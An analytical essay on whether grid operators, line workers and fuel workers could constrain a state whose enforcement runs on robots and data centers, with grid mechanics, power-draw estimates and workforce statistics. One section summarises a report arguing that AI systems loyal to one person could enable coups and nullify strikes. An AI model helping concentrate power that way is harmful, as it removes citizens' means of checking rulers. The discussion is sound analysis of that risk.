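# Electricity workers and automated enforcement: how far a robot and data-center security force depends on the people who run the power grid

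## How a power grid works and what security machines draw from it

An automated security apparatus consists of the drones, robots, sensors and data centers a state uses to watch, police or fight with few human enforcers. Such a state needs fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. But its machines need electricity, which still depends on people who monitor the grid from control rooms, tend turbines, climb towers and drive coal trains. If enough of these people stopped work, the machines would eventually lose power. How soon that would happen depends on how the grid behaves without its staff and how much power the machines use.

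### From the power plant to the socket

A power plant turns fuel, falling water, wind or sunlight into electricity. In most plants, steam, hot gas, water or wind spins a turbine, which spins a generator; solar panels use neither. Transformers beside the plant then raise the voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over long distances. Transmission lines carry the power across regions at up to hundreds of thousands of volts, according to *The Grid*, an introduction by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Near a city, the lines end at a substation, where transformers change the voltage and switches route the power. There the voltage drops to tens of thousands of volts, and distribution lines carry the power through the streets to smaller transformers, which lower the voltage to the 120 or 240 volts of an American outlet. A large factory or data center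 usually has its own substation.

Power lines don't store energy, and although batteries and reservoirs hold some in reserve, the power going into the grid must equal the power coming out at every instant. Frequency shows whether the two are balanced. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from NERC, the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, compares an interconnected grid to one large machine in which every generator turns in step. If customers take more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe). If they take less, it rises. Small changes are normal, but if frequency falls too far, protective switches disconnect generators to prevent damage, which deepens the shortage and can force more plants offline.

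When a large power plant fails, the heavy rotors of the remaining generators and of customers' motors keep turning and give up some of their energy for the first few seconds. The Western Interstate Energy Board (2016), an organization of western states and provinces, notes that this inertia is a physical property of the spinning machines, not a control action. Governors, which are devices on each generator, then feed in more steam, gas or water when the shaft slows. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) calls this primary control and defines it as local, meaning that each device responds to what it measures on the spot. Secondary control comes from a central control room, either by hand or through automatic generation control, software that adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold frequency steady and keep power exchanges at agreed levels.

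The software works from a single number, the area control error. In simplified form:

area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) + bias × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The bias converts hertz into megawatts (MW, millions of watts) according to the size of the region. For example, a region has agreed to export 100 MW but is exporting only 70, and frequency is 0.02 hertz low. With a bias of 500 MW per hertz, the error is −30 MW for the missing exports and −10 MW for the low frequency, or −40 MW in total. The software then signals plants in the region to produce 40 MW more.

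If none of this is enough, load shedding cuts off some users to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do it automatically when frequency falls too far, and control rooms can also order it.

Voltage, like frequency, can move outside safe limits and cause a blackout. On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the report of an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, lists poor voltage control among many interacting causes. Voltage rose fast, generators disconnected, and voltage rose further. Some 2.2 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of generation in southern Spain disconnected within 20 seconds, according to a presentation by EPRI (2025), the electricity industry's research institute. The trade site Digital Substation puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds, which left operators little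 time to diagnose the fault or telephone a power plant.

Restoring the grid afterwards required people. A dead grid needs a black start, which is a restart from plants that need no outside power. Engineers then rebuild the network outward from those plants, reconnecting customers in blocks that match the generation they have running. In Spain and Portugal, hydropower plants provided the black start, and restoration began at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had re-energized every transmission substation by 4:00 the next morning and restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00.

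### The people on shift

A system operator works in a control room, balancing supply and demand and directing switching on the grid. Much of the work goes through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets operators monitor and switch distant equipment. On an ordinary shift, the operator watches flows and voltages, keeps the area control error within limits and writes switching orders that route current around a line so that a crew can work on it safely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, a US government guide to these occupations, also lists emergencies as part of the job, because a failed transformer or line can set off a cascade of failures if nobody deals with it. Shifts last 8 or 12 hours and rotate through day and night.

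A plant technician operates or maintains the machinery of a power plant. American statistics treat operating and repairing as separate occupations, but *On the grid* (Bastian, 2008) notes that some plants combine them. Technicians start and stop generators, adjust their output as demand changes, walk the plant reading gauges, and test and repair electrical equipment. They are hard to replace quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of training and on-site experience to become fully competent. A nuclear operator's license covers only one plant, so even an experienced operator has to qualify again to work at another.

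Line workers build, inspect and repair power lines. Monitoring equipment finds many faults, but a person still goes out, often in the weather that caused the fault, and replaces the broken transformer, breaker or fuse. Bastian writes that line workers' apprenticeships take up to five years.

Supervisory engineers are the middle-ranking technical staff who direct manual workers in plants and on the grid. They plan maintenance, decide what can safely come out of service and take charge when something breaks. In American plants, shift supervisors and, at nuclear stations, senior reactor operators do much of this work. Many of them used to be operators, so they are the obvious people to run a plant when other workers walk out, and a walkout is more serious if they join it.

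Thermal power plants depend on miners, train and barge crews, and gas field and pipeline workers for their fuel. These workers work for different companies from the plant staff and often belong to different unions. Without them, a plant has only the fuel already in its yard or pipeline.

### What stops first when people stop

If all the grid's workers left at once, the lights would stay on at first. Governors and automatic generation control would keep correcting small imbalances between supply and demand, and on a mild day with no faults that might be enough for some hours. But demand climbs every morning, and operators have to bring more plants on to meet it. When a line trips, they also have to reroute the power before neighboring lines overload.

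Nobody has tested how long a power grid would run without its workers. The most detailed estimate comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, a humorous newspaper-style column that SDStaff Una, a power-plant engineer, wrote some time after the North American blackout of August 2003. The column is old and informal, but Una drew on months spent in control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators and other specialists.

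| Plant type | Likely running time with nobody there | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | A critical alarm every 1–3 hours; coal bunkers that need refilling |
| Gas, combined-cycle (with a steam stage) | A day or two | More controls and moving parts; falling pipeline pressure |
| Gas, simple turbine | About three days at one plant, with brief daily adjustments | Pipeline pressure, which may last 1–3 days |
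| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An alarm that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The network would fail before most of the plants did. SDStaff Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours, much of the system would be unstable within 12, and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. In a similar exercise, National Geographic has fossil-fuel plants shutting down within a day without a continuous fuel supply. Coal generated about half of American electricity when Una's column appeared and generates far less now, so the 24-hour figure may be too short for today's grid. It would be unwise to rely on it for anything more precise than a range of hours to a few days.

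The grid lasts much longer if some staff remain and have warning. In the column's slower scenario, operators cut off whole districts, switch off non-critical alarms and ignore emissions rules. They also split the grid by islanding, which means running a site or region on its own generation, disconnected from the main grid. In the 2003 blackout, an island in western New York kept nearly 6,000 MW in service and later helped restart the rest of the grid. Fuel then limits how long plants can run. Coal plants had perhaps 45 to 60 days of coal on hand, enough for six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants could go a year or more before refueling, while gas plants had little or no storage and depended daily on pipeline staff. A government facing a strike is much more likely to have some staff left than to lose everyone at once, and it can choose whose power to cut.

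Repair is the slowest function to fail. A grid can go without line crews for a while in fine weather if little breaks, but each unrepaired fault removes a spare route for power, leaving fewer when the next storm hits. Most governments exempted network repair teams from the 2020 lockdowns because, according to ACHR News' *The Coronavirus Crisis*, the work is labor-intensive and has to happen on site. In *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020) identify absence as the main stress a pandemic puts on a utility. They worry most about lost knowledge, which a company can rebuild only at great expense. The history they review is reassuring about small absences but offers little evidence about large ones. Utilities feared mass absence in the 2009 flu pandemic, but there is no documented case of it hampering their work.

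### What the machines draw

A force of 10,000 ground robots, each recharging a 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery four times a day, would use 40,000 kWh a day. Averaged over 24 hours, that is about 1,700 kilowatts (1.7 MW), or roughly what 1,700 households use.

The battery size is a reasonable middle value. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* gives the company's four-legged robot a 564 watt-hour battery and a typical running time of about 90 minutes. The B2, a heavier four-legged robot that Unitree sells as a civilian machine, carries 2,250 watt-hours and runs for four to six hours. At four charges a day, 10,000 Spots would draw an average of 0.9 MW, and 10,000 B2s would draw 3.75 MW. Four charges keep a Spot walking for only six hours, but 10,000 Spots would average under 4 MW even if they could walk around the clock. Charging losses would add a little. Flying drones have different batteries,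 so a large drone fleet would need a separate calculation.

Data centers use power on a much larger scale. The International Energy Agency's overview *Artificial intelligence* puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 MW and says that large AI centers can exceed 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at one of the largest, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 MW in November 2026, before counting cooling. For comparison, San Diego averages about 800 MW. The data center figures are estimates of capacity, and a site does not always run at full power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts over 350 campuses above 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021, though they may not all be built.

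| Load | Power (MW) | Multiple of the robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots, 1 kWh, four charges a day | 1.7 | 1 |
| Traditional data center | 10–25 | 6–15 |
| Large AI data center | 100 | 60 |
| Planned US government capacity at Amazon | 1,300 | 780 |
| New Carlisle, computing hardware only | 1,037 | 620 |

So computing makes up most of the demand, by a wide margin. It would take 600,000 of these robots to draw as much power as one 100 MW data center.

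The amount of computing a security force would need is far less certain than the capacity of a robot's battery. The closest thing to a real figure is Amazon's plan to add nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, in regions that include those for secret and top-secret work. Amazon lists automatic threat detection from satellite images and sensor data among the uses, along with drug discovery and energy research, but doesn't say how the capacity would be split. A state might manage its cameras and patrols with a small fraction of that. The energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's April 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, although video generation and multi-step "agentic" work can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Even if all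 the force's computing fitted into one traditional data center, it would draw at least six times as much power as the robots. Cameras could be the second-largest load, since a million of them at an assumed 10 watts each would draw 10 MW.

AI computing is also a difficult load for a grid, which has to match supply to demand every second. The IEA reports that the servers' power draw repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. At a 100 MW site, that would be a swing of about 50 MW, or thirty times the average draw of the robot fleet. Site operators are installing batteries to smooth the swings.

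A power cut would affect robots and data centers differently. Robots carry their own batteries, so a fleet of B2s in constant use would last four to six hours, and one that worked in rotation might last a day. Portugal and Spain needed 12 to 16 hours to restore their grids in 2025. A data center needs uninterrupted power, so it must have generators on site for any outage that outlasts its batteries. These can form part of a microgrid, a local network with its own generation and controls that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. The largest AI campuses in the Uptime Institute's count are planned to operate entirely off the grid, on their own multi-gigawatt power plants. They would then not depend on the public grid's line workers, but they would need plant technicians and, if they burn gas, a pipeline.

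## Theories of whether rulers would still need energy workers

A data center that runs on its own gas plant still needs technicians to keep the plant going. The technicians' leverage depends on how much rulers need the people they rule, and on what those people can do to use that dependence. Some recent writing on AI suggests that rulers will soon stop needing them, while older theories of power hold that every ruler needs people's cooperation.

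### The argument that AI ends the dependence

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators rely on others. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and the economy needs a broad workforce. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. The report then considers AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and controls robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual laborers. If such systems were loyal to one person, that person could take power without persuading anyone else to help. Strikes and civil disobedience against the coup "might be rendered ineffective" because AI workers would replace the strikers.

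The argument has five premises, and they fit energy workers less evenly than soldiers.

| Premise | Soldiers | Energy workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers depend on them today | Yes | Yes, as part of the wider workforce |
| They can refuse | By disobeying orders | By striking |
| Machines will be able to do their work | Drones and armed robots | Control software, plus robots that can repair lines and turbines |
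| Someone will put the machines to work | Rival armies force the pace | Much weaker pressure |
| The machines will obey the ruler | They must follow illegal orders | They only have to keep working |

Forethought expects AI companies and armies to automate quickly because their rivals will. This argument for fast deployment is weaker for the grid, because a power company with a regional monopoly has no such rival. Automating would save it wages, but it would also take the blame for a blackout. A leader might still order automation to get rid of unreliable staff, and Forethought's report allows for governments automating for that reason.

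An automated grid is easier to make obedient than a robot army. Robot soldiers would have to be built to fire on a crowd when ordered, and engineers, courts or the public might object to building them. Software that holds the grid's frequency at 60 hertz works the same way whoever is in charge, so no one has to design it to be loyal.

Seizing power can also take far fewer people than running a national grid. Coups have succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only 10 in Ghana in 1981, so a mostly human army could still contain enough robots for a coup. But the new ruler would need the grid to keep running afterward. The Forethought argument is therefore stronger on seizing power than on keeping it, at least until machines can do the physical work.

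*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, raises a similar worry based on history. It finds that elites shared power partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws, for example, came around major wars. If machines fight the wars and do the factory work, elites still bear the burdens of democracy, such as redistribution, but get less in return. Von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is too young to provide much data.

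This argument is about rulers needing millions of people, and far fewer people run a grid. A ruler who still needed control-room operators would have a reason to pay them well, but little reason to give everyone else a vote. Von Knebel mentions the Gulf states, whose rulers use public services to consolidate their power without democracy. The review also concentrates on reforms that leaders chose or helped along, so it covers little of what workers can force on a government by stopping work.

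### Rule by cooperation

Gene Sharp, the best-known theorist of nonviolent action, argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from six sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the punishments they can inflict). All six depend on other people's cooperation, even sanctions, which someone has to carry out.

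Energy workers have always supplied rulers with skills and material resources. If a state's enforcers ran on electricity, energy workers would also supply part of its sanctions, or means of punishing disobedience, which once came from police and soldiers. In Sharp's theory, disobedience thwarts a ruler more when more people disobey, more institutions join them and the ruler depends on them more. A small number of helpers may therefore be able to thwart a ruler who depends on them heavily. Automation reduces the number of helpers but may increase the ruler's dependence on those who remain.

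AI challenges another of Sharp's claims, that rulers need more help to control a population more closely. Software can now monitor camera feeds that would once have taken thousands of officers to watch, so a ruler needs fewer informers and clerks but more electricity.

The political scientist Brian Martin argues in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that Sharp's picture of rulers and subjects is too simple. Workers differ in status, pay and ethnicity, he writes, and a regime can use favors to keep some of them loyal. Technology also matters, because a community that can feed and shelter itself can more easily withdraw support. Few cities could feed and shelter themselves without electricity. Grid workers who cut the power would also cut off their own families, and quite possibly hospitals, which makes a power cut harder to use against a regime than a strike at a car factory.

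Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist at Columbia University, argues in *Carbon democracy* (2009) that the layout of the energy system shaped what workers could demand. Before coal, people got energy from fields, forests and rivers spread across the countryside. Coal moved in great quantities along a few railways, canals and ports, and the large numbers of workers at the junctions could "slow, disrupt or cut off" the flow. American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries between 1881 and 1905. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 shocked the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, into dropping Bismarck's hard-line social policy and backing labor reforms. The Kaiser commanded one of the strongest armies in Europe, so this is fairly good evidence that an armed ruler can give way to energy workers. Mitchell adds that such strikes did not always succeed.

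It isn't clear how much of the coal workers' leverage came from their position in the energy supply and how much from their numbers. A Columbia News summary of Mitchell's later book on the subject mentions both the large number of workers that coal required and their ability to shut down the system. A modern grid is controlled from fewer points than the coal trade was, and by far fewer people. If the strikers' leverage in 1889 came mainly from their numbers, the coal strikes are a poor guide to what a few shifts of grid operators could achieve.

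### Measuring positional power

Positional power is the leverage workers have because other activities stop when theirs does. The idea goes back at least to John Dunlop, an American labor economist who saw the effect of wildcat strikes while serving on a wartime labor board. *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody 2023) traces the idea from Dunlop to the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone, who tried to measure this power.

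Perrone used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose that a steelmaker spends 10 cents on electricity for each dollar of steel, while a carmaker spends 2 cents on electricity and 20 cents on steel for each dollar of cars. The carmaker's direct use of electricity is 2 cents. The steel in the car took another 2 cents (20% of 10), so the total is 4. Real chains run on through the suppliers' own suppliers, and economists usually add them up with a matrix:

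total requirements = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here A holds each industry's direct purchases per dollar of output, and I, the identity matrix, represents the dollar of output. Each higher power of A adds purchases one step further back in the supply chain. If an industry's product appears in many other industries' totals, a strike there can do widespread damage.

In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), Perrone looked for a link between workers' positional power and how readily they strike. By Moody's account, though, positional power had little effect on how readily workers struck and some effect on their wages. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike alone may have been enough to raise pay. If so, a ruler might deal with such workers by paying them more before they walk out.

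Wallace, Griffin and Rubin (1989), in *The Positional Power of American Labor, 1963–1977*, applied the same approach to American industries. But an industry is a crude unit, because a billing clerk and a system operator at the same utility get the same score. *Structural Leverage at Work* (2026), a conference paper, applies the measure to occupations instead. It combines American input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs, then maps how a stoppage in one occupation could spread to others.

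Measuring inputs by price is a bigger problem for electricity, because spending understates how much a firm depends on it. The carmaker in the example spends 2% of its revenue on power, but a power cut stops all its production. Input-output tables also leave out stocks and substitutes, so a factory with a month's steel in its yard looks as exposed as one with none. The tables help show where a stoppage would spread, but not how soon it would do damage or whether it would harm the government.

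### When a walkout constrains an armed ruler

Together, these theories imply that a strike would give energy workers leverage over rulers only if nobody else can do the work in time, stocks run out before the strikers give in, the power cut reaches the security forces as well as civilians, and the workers can act together under threat.

Many strikes fail because the employer can replace the strikers. Martin gives the example of factory employees who leave to start production on their own, and says the old company usually has little trouble hiring others. The historian John Womack, whose work Moody reviews, insists that workers' power comes from their position rather than their skill, and points to the janitors without whom an office tower soon becomes unusable. He is right about the janitors, but the owner can replace them within days. Workers' position determines what a strike shuts down,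 but how long the shutdown lasts depends on how hard they are to replace. Nuclear operators are much harder to replace than janitors. Training isn't the only obstacle, and the British government's plan to replace striking power workers with troops in Northern Ireland failed in 1974. However, a ruler may need to restore only part of the service.

Stockpiled coal gives a ruler time to outlast a miners' strike. When about 260,000 coal miners in England and Wales walked out in March 1890, northern manufacturers were soon close to running out of coal, according to press reports that Mitchell cites. Power plants, however, can make their coal last for months by cutting output, and few miners could go that long without wages. Nobody can stockpile the work of control-room operators, so a strike by them puts pressure on a government much sooner than a miners' strike does, even though there are far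 more miners.

When Winston Churchill took charge of the British Navy in 1911, it needed high-quality coal from South Wales, where miners were striking. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017) recounts Churchill's fear that strikes would limit the fleet's ability to maneuver, and the decision to move the ships from coal to oil. Welsh miners could still hurt British industry after that, but they had much less hold over the Navy. Similarly, if a government cut off residential districts during a strike and kept its data centers running, the strike might still damage the economy and make people angry, but the machines used to police them would have power.

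A ruler can deal with unorganized people one by one, as Sharp points out, so workers have to refuse as a group, which is difficult when the state is watching. This was easier for coal miners, who usually worked in pairs underground, made their own decisions and rarely saw a supervisor. Control-room operators, by contrast, work in a room full of recorded phone lines. Katy Fox-Hodess, who studies dockworkers, argues in the book that Moody reviews that the state is more likely to intervene in more strategic industries. In 2002, for instance, President George W. Bush used the Taft-Hartley Act, an American labor law, to halt action by West Coast dockworkers. Fox-Hodess also finds that dockworkers tend to be weak wherever unions in general are weak, however important the port.

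The timing comes down to three quantities. Let S be the number of days the security forces can run on stocks, their own generators and whatever the remaining staff supply. Let R be the days the ruler needs to bring in replacements, and H the days the workers can hold out. The walkout cuts off the security forces only if

S < R and S < H

Suppose a base has 14 days of diesel and the government needs 30 days to train soldiers to run the power plants. If the strikers hold out for only 10 days, they lose even though nobody has replaced them. If they hold out for 20, the base has no power from day 14 to day 20. A ruler who expects the strike to outlast the diesel may settle on day 5, so a credible threat can work before the base loses power. But if the base has its own power plant, fuel supply and loyal crew, it can run indefinitely, and the strikers can't win by outlasting its supply.

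### If automation reaches the grid

Defenders of the AI argument can reply that all of this is temporary. If robots can replace soldiers, they can eventually replace line workers, and R falls to the time it takes to switch the robots on. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production. The report adds that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. On the grid, software has so far taken over much more of the balancing than of the repair work.

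Rulers can also reduce their dependence on energy workers by changing the energy system, without waiting for robots to replace them. *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (Morris, 2017) summarizes Mitchell's account, in which oil replaced labor-intensive coal partly to limit democratic demands. A government could do something similar by putting solar panels and batteries at its bases. It would still need people to repair them, but it could choose those people for their loyalty.

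The leverage of energy workers depends heavily on whether armies or power grids are automated first. If armies are first, which seems likely given competitive pressures, there will be a period when robots have replaced the soldiers who could refuse orders but the grid still needs human workers. During those years, grid staff would be among the few people who could stop a government by refusing to work. Striking would also be dangerous, because automated enforcers would carry out orders against strikers without hesitation.

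The workers' best answer is that automation seldom removes everyone and makes those who remain harder to do without. Suppose that 1,000 people run a system and any 100 of them could stop it by leaving together. If automation cuts the staff to 20 and any 2 could then stop it, each striker can do fifty times as much damage. There is some evidence for this from warehouses. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas argued that Amazon's AI-directed technology basically cancels out its workers' positional power, but Moody disagrees, because people still load the trucks, move goods between the automated parts and deal with frequent glitches, and they can disrupt the flow at any of those points. However, Amazon's warehouses still employ thousands of people, so they aren't evidence of what happens when only a handful are left.

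The loyalty of a small group of workers would also be cheap to buy. Paying 20 people $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, compared with $1 billion for 1,000 people. The government could house the 20 on a base, vet their relatives and watch them all day. Two strikers might be enough to stop the system, but they would be easy to arrest, and the other 18 may be too well paid to join them. Whether having so few workers gives them more or less power over the government probably depends on how quickly it could train a replacement.

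Theory can't establish how many people a grid needs, how long soldiers would take to learn the work, or how many days of fuel a security force keeps. It also can't predict whether well-paid technicians would refuse to cooperate with a government they feared, knowing that their own homes would lose power first.

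## Counts of the people who run power systems

About 43,700 people in the United States ran power plants or directed the flow of electricity in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding the people who repair lines and substations brings the total to roughly 192,000. Most other jobs in the industry, such as billing and customer service, could stop for weeks without anyone losing power.

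### The American workforce

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* counts 127,400 line workers in 2024, a year earlier than the other figures. The Bureau's *Electrical and Electronics Installers and Repairers* counts another 20,900 people who maintain equipment in power stations and substations, including the relays that disconnect faulty equipment. Both count jobs by occupation, regardless of employer. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, a page in a US government-sponsored database of occupations, gives the share of each group that works for utilities.

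| Occupation | Jobs | Projected change over ten years | Share employed by utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators, except nuclear | 29,800 | −5% | 69% |
| Dispatchers (system operators) | 8,600 | +1% | 69% |
| Nuclear reactor operators | 5,200 | −6% | 77% |
| Line workers | 127,400 | +7% | 48% |
| Power station, substation and relay repairers | 20,900 | +10% | 66% |

The Bureau expects the number of operators and dispatchers to fall 4%, from 43,700 to 42,000, by 2035, mainly because plants are getting larger and more efficient and modern control rooms automate some tasks. Such forecasts are shaky for small occupations. The Bureau's 2024–34 projections, which O*NET OnLine uses, showed the number of dispatchers falling, but its 2025–35 projections show it rising slightly. The Bureau expects stronger growth among repair workers, partly because of the strain on the grid. If it is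 right, the United States will depend on about as many grid workers in 2035 as it does now, with more of them in the field.

Utilities employ fewer than half of the line workers. Construction contractors employ another 30%, or about 38,000 people, and local governments 10%. A utility whose own crews walked out could try to hire contractors, if the contractors' crews would cross the picket line. Utilities have fewer outside reactor operators to call on.

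FRED's *Employment for Utilities* (2026), a Bureau series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, shows 420,600 jobs in electric power in 2025. Employment fell from 550,200 in 1990 to 380,600 in 2021, although Americans were using more electricity, and has since risen by about a tenth. Outsourcing may explain some of the decline, because the series excludes line workers who move to contractors. The utilities' shares in the table imply that about 105,000 of the 2025 jobs, or a quarter, are in the five occupations. The rest include engineers, mechanics and managers.

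The US Energy Department counted 933,800 workers in power generation alone in 2024, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Quietly Rolls Out Latest Yearly Energy Jobs Report*. That is more than twice the Bureau's figure for the whole electric power industry that year, because the department also counts people who build plants and make equipment. The Bureau's narrower count is a better guide to the effect of a strike, because plants under construction don't yet supply power.

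The 8,600 dispatchers can't all do each other's jobs. Those who direct the high-voltage grid need a certificate from NERC, which has separate exams for balancing supply and demand, for transmission, for the two combined, and for overall reliability. Holders must complete continuing education every three years to keep it. Many dispatchers on local distribution networks don't need the certificate, so they couldn't simply move to a transmission desk, but some engineers, trainers and managers keep their certificates current and could fill in.

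### Five people for every seat

A control-room seat that is never empty takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people at 40 hours each. People also take holidays, fall ill and go on courses. If each spends six weeks a year on leave or sick and two in training, 44 working weeks remain, which is 1,760 hours:

people per seat = hours in a year ÷ hours each person covers = 8,760 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 5

The answer is the same for twelve-hour shifts if people work the same total hours. At five people per seat, America's 43,700 operators and dispatchers could fill about 8,700 seats around the clock, and its 8,600 dispatchers alone could fill about 1,700. So at three in the morning, probably no more than 1,700 people are directing the country's flow of electricity. The number may be lower, since some dispatchers plan or train during the day.

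In an emergency, an employer could fill each seat with fewer people. Someone who works a 12-hour shift every day covers 84 hours a week, so two people can cover a seat that normally takes five. If three-fifths of the operators walked out, the others could still fill every seat until they became too exhausted or made too many mistakes to continue. That assumes the people who stay are qualified for the empty seats, which is unlikely if a whole control room leaves together.

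### The world and China

The IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025) estimates that 22.6 million people worked in electricity in 2024. It expected growth of 3.4% in 2025, which would bring the total to about 23.4 million. The agency estimates jobs with a model based on investment, capacity and production, and checks the model against labor statistics and company data. The results depend on what it includes. The agency raised its estimate for the whole energy workforce, including fuel and car manufacturing, by 6.7 million between editions, mainly by adding categories and refining the model.

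Almost half of the electricity workers build new capacity, with 7.3 million in construction and 3.5 million in factories. If they stopped work, the grid would expand more slowly, but existing customers would keep their power. Another 9.4 million work in professional and utility services, which include maintenance technicians and grid operators but also regulators and design engineers. The last 2.5 million are in wholesale and transport, and some of them deliver fuel. So probably about 9 or 10 million people keep the existing supply running. This excludes the 6.1 million people the IEA counts in coal supply and the 12.4 million in oil and gas, many of whom produce fuel for vehicles, heating or industry.

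Grids employ 8.5 million of the 22.6 million workers, including a small number in battery storage. About 4.8 million of them, or 56%, worked in operation and maintenance in 2024, down from 59% in 2019. Smart meters have replaced many meter readers, and drones are taking over routine line inspections. But the share also fell because construction grew, so the drop overstates how many operating jobs have disappeared.

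China is the most important authoritarian case, with 8.2 million electricity workers. Solar power employs 3 million of them, mostly to make or install panels. Grids employ 2.4 million, 42% of them in construction. The other 1.4 million or so run and repair the network or supply equipment for it. Coal power employs 1 million people, and another 2.8 million mine or supply coal.

A state can't easily house 1.4 million people on guarded bases or vet all their relatives, the way it might with a crew of 20. But paying each of them a loyalty bonus of $10,000 a year would cost $14 billion a year, which a state of China's size could afford. Paying only the people who are hardest to replace would cost less, if the state could identify them.

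### Staff per gigawatt

Nuclear plants employ about three times as many people per gigawatt of capacity as gas plants. Each estimate below is the IEA's job total multiplied by the share of workers who run existing plants, then divided by a rounded figure for world capacity at the end of 2024.

| Plant type | Jobs worldwide (millions) | Share running existing plants | World capacity (GW) | People per GW |
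|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1.2 | 30% | 380 | 950 |
| Wind | 1.7 | up to 40% | 1,130 | up to 600 |
| Coal | 2.2 | 57% | 2,150 | 580 |
| Hydroelectric | 2.0 | about 30% | 1,440 | 420 |
| Gas, all types | 1.2 | about half | 1,900 | 320 |
| Solar | 5.0 | up to 12% | 2,000 | up to 300 |

These are rough world averages. They include contractors and office staff as well as people at the plant, and they give a lot of weight to countries where labor is cheap. The hydroelectric row is the least reliable because its share is the average for all low-emission plants. The wind share includes parts dealers and truck drivers. The solar share is what remains after subtracting construction, manufacturing, wholesale and transport. A modern combined-cycle gas plant in a rich country would need far fewer people than the number in the gas row.

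In the United States, nuclear plants also have more operators per gigawatt than other plants. The country has 5,200 reactor operators for about 97 GW of nuclear capacity, or 54 per gigawatt. Other plants have 29,800 operators for roughly 1,200 GW, or about 25 per gigawatt. These figures exclude other workers, such as mechanics and guards.

Nuclear plants need so many people because a mistake can be catastrophic. They employ licensed operators, radiation specialists and armed guards, and they test their safety systems constantly. A coal plant has to unload, crush and burn thousands of tons of fuel a day, then get rid of the ash. Gas arrives by pipe and burns cleanly enough that a small crew can look after a large turbine. Hydroelectric plants have no fuel to handle, and their machinery is slow and sturdy, though someone has to maintain the dam.

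Wind and solar farms are different because they consist of many small units. A wind technician drives from tower to tower and climbs each one. If the technicians stayed home, turbines would stop one at a time over weeks or months, and losing the first few would hardly affect the grid. A solar farm would keep running even longer, since panels have almost no moving parts. But a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity, so the difference in staff per unit of electricity is smaller than it appears in the table.

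The number of staff per gigawatt depends on a plant's size as well as its fuel. If a plant needs two people on shift at all times, whatever its output, it needs ten staff in total. That is 10 per gigawatt at a 1,000 MW plant and 1,000 per gigawatt at a 10 MW plant. A government that moved its bases onto small private power stations would therefore depend on fewer people at each site but might need more in total, unless it ran the stations remotely.

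### How hard they are to replace

How quickly a ruler could replace these workers depends mostly on training, which takes several years for plant operators and dispatchers. Line workers' training programs last up to three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and apprentices can do most tasks unsupervised after three or four years on the job. Substation repairers often start as electricians, so a government could retrain electricians, who already know how to work safely around electricity. That would be faster than training beginners, although electricians who wire houses would have a lot to learn about 400,000-volt transformers.

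Future reactor operators usually start in unlicensed jobs at a nuclear plant. They must then pass a medical exam and a licensing exam, followed by more exams every year. Some come from the US Navy, which runs reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers. The armed forces therefore have people with relevant skills, but submarine reactors differ from civilian ones. A ruler willing to ignore licensing rules could put them to work sooner, but would be taking a serious risk.

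Normal recruitment is far too slow to replace a whole workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 3,400 openings a year for operators and dispatchers, all to replace people who leave. At that rate, filling all 43,700 jobs would take nearly 13 years, because the training system is built to replace only about 8% of the workforce each year. A government in a crisis would hire faster, shorten the courses and call back retirees, so the 13-year figure isn't a forecast of how long a strike could last.

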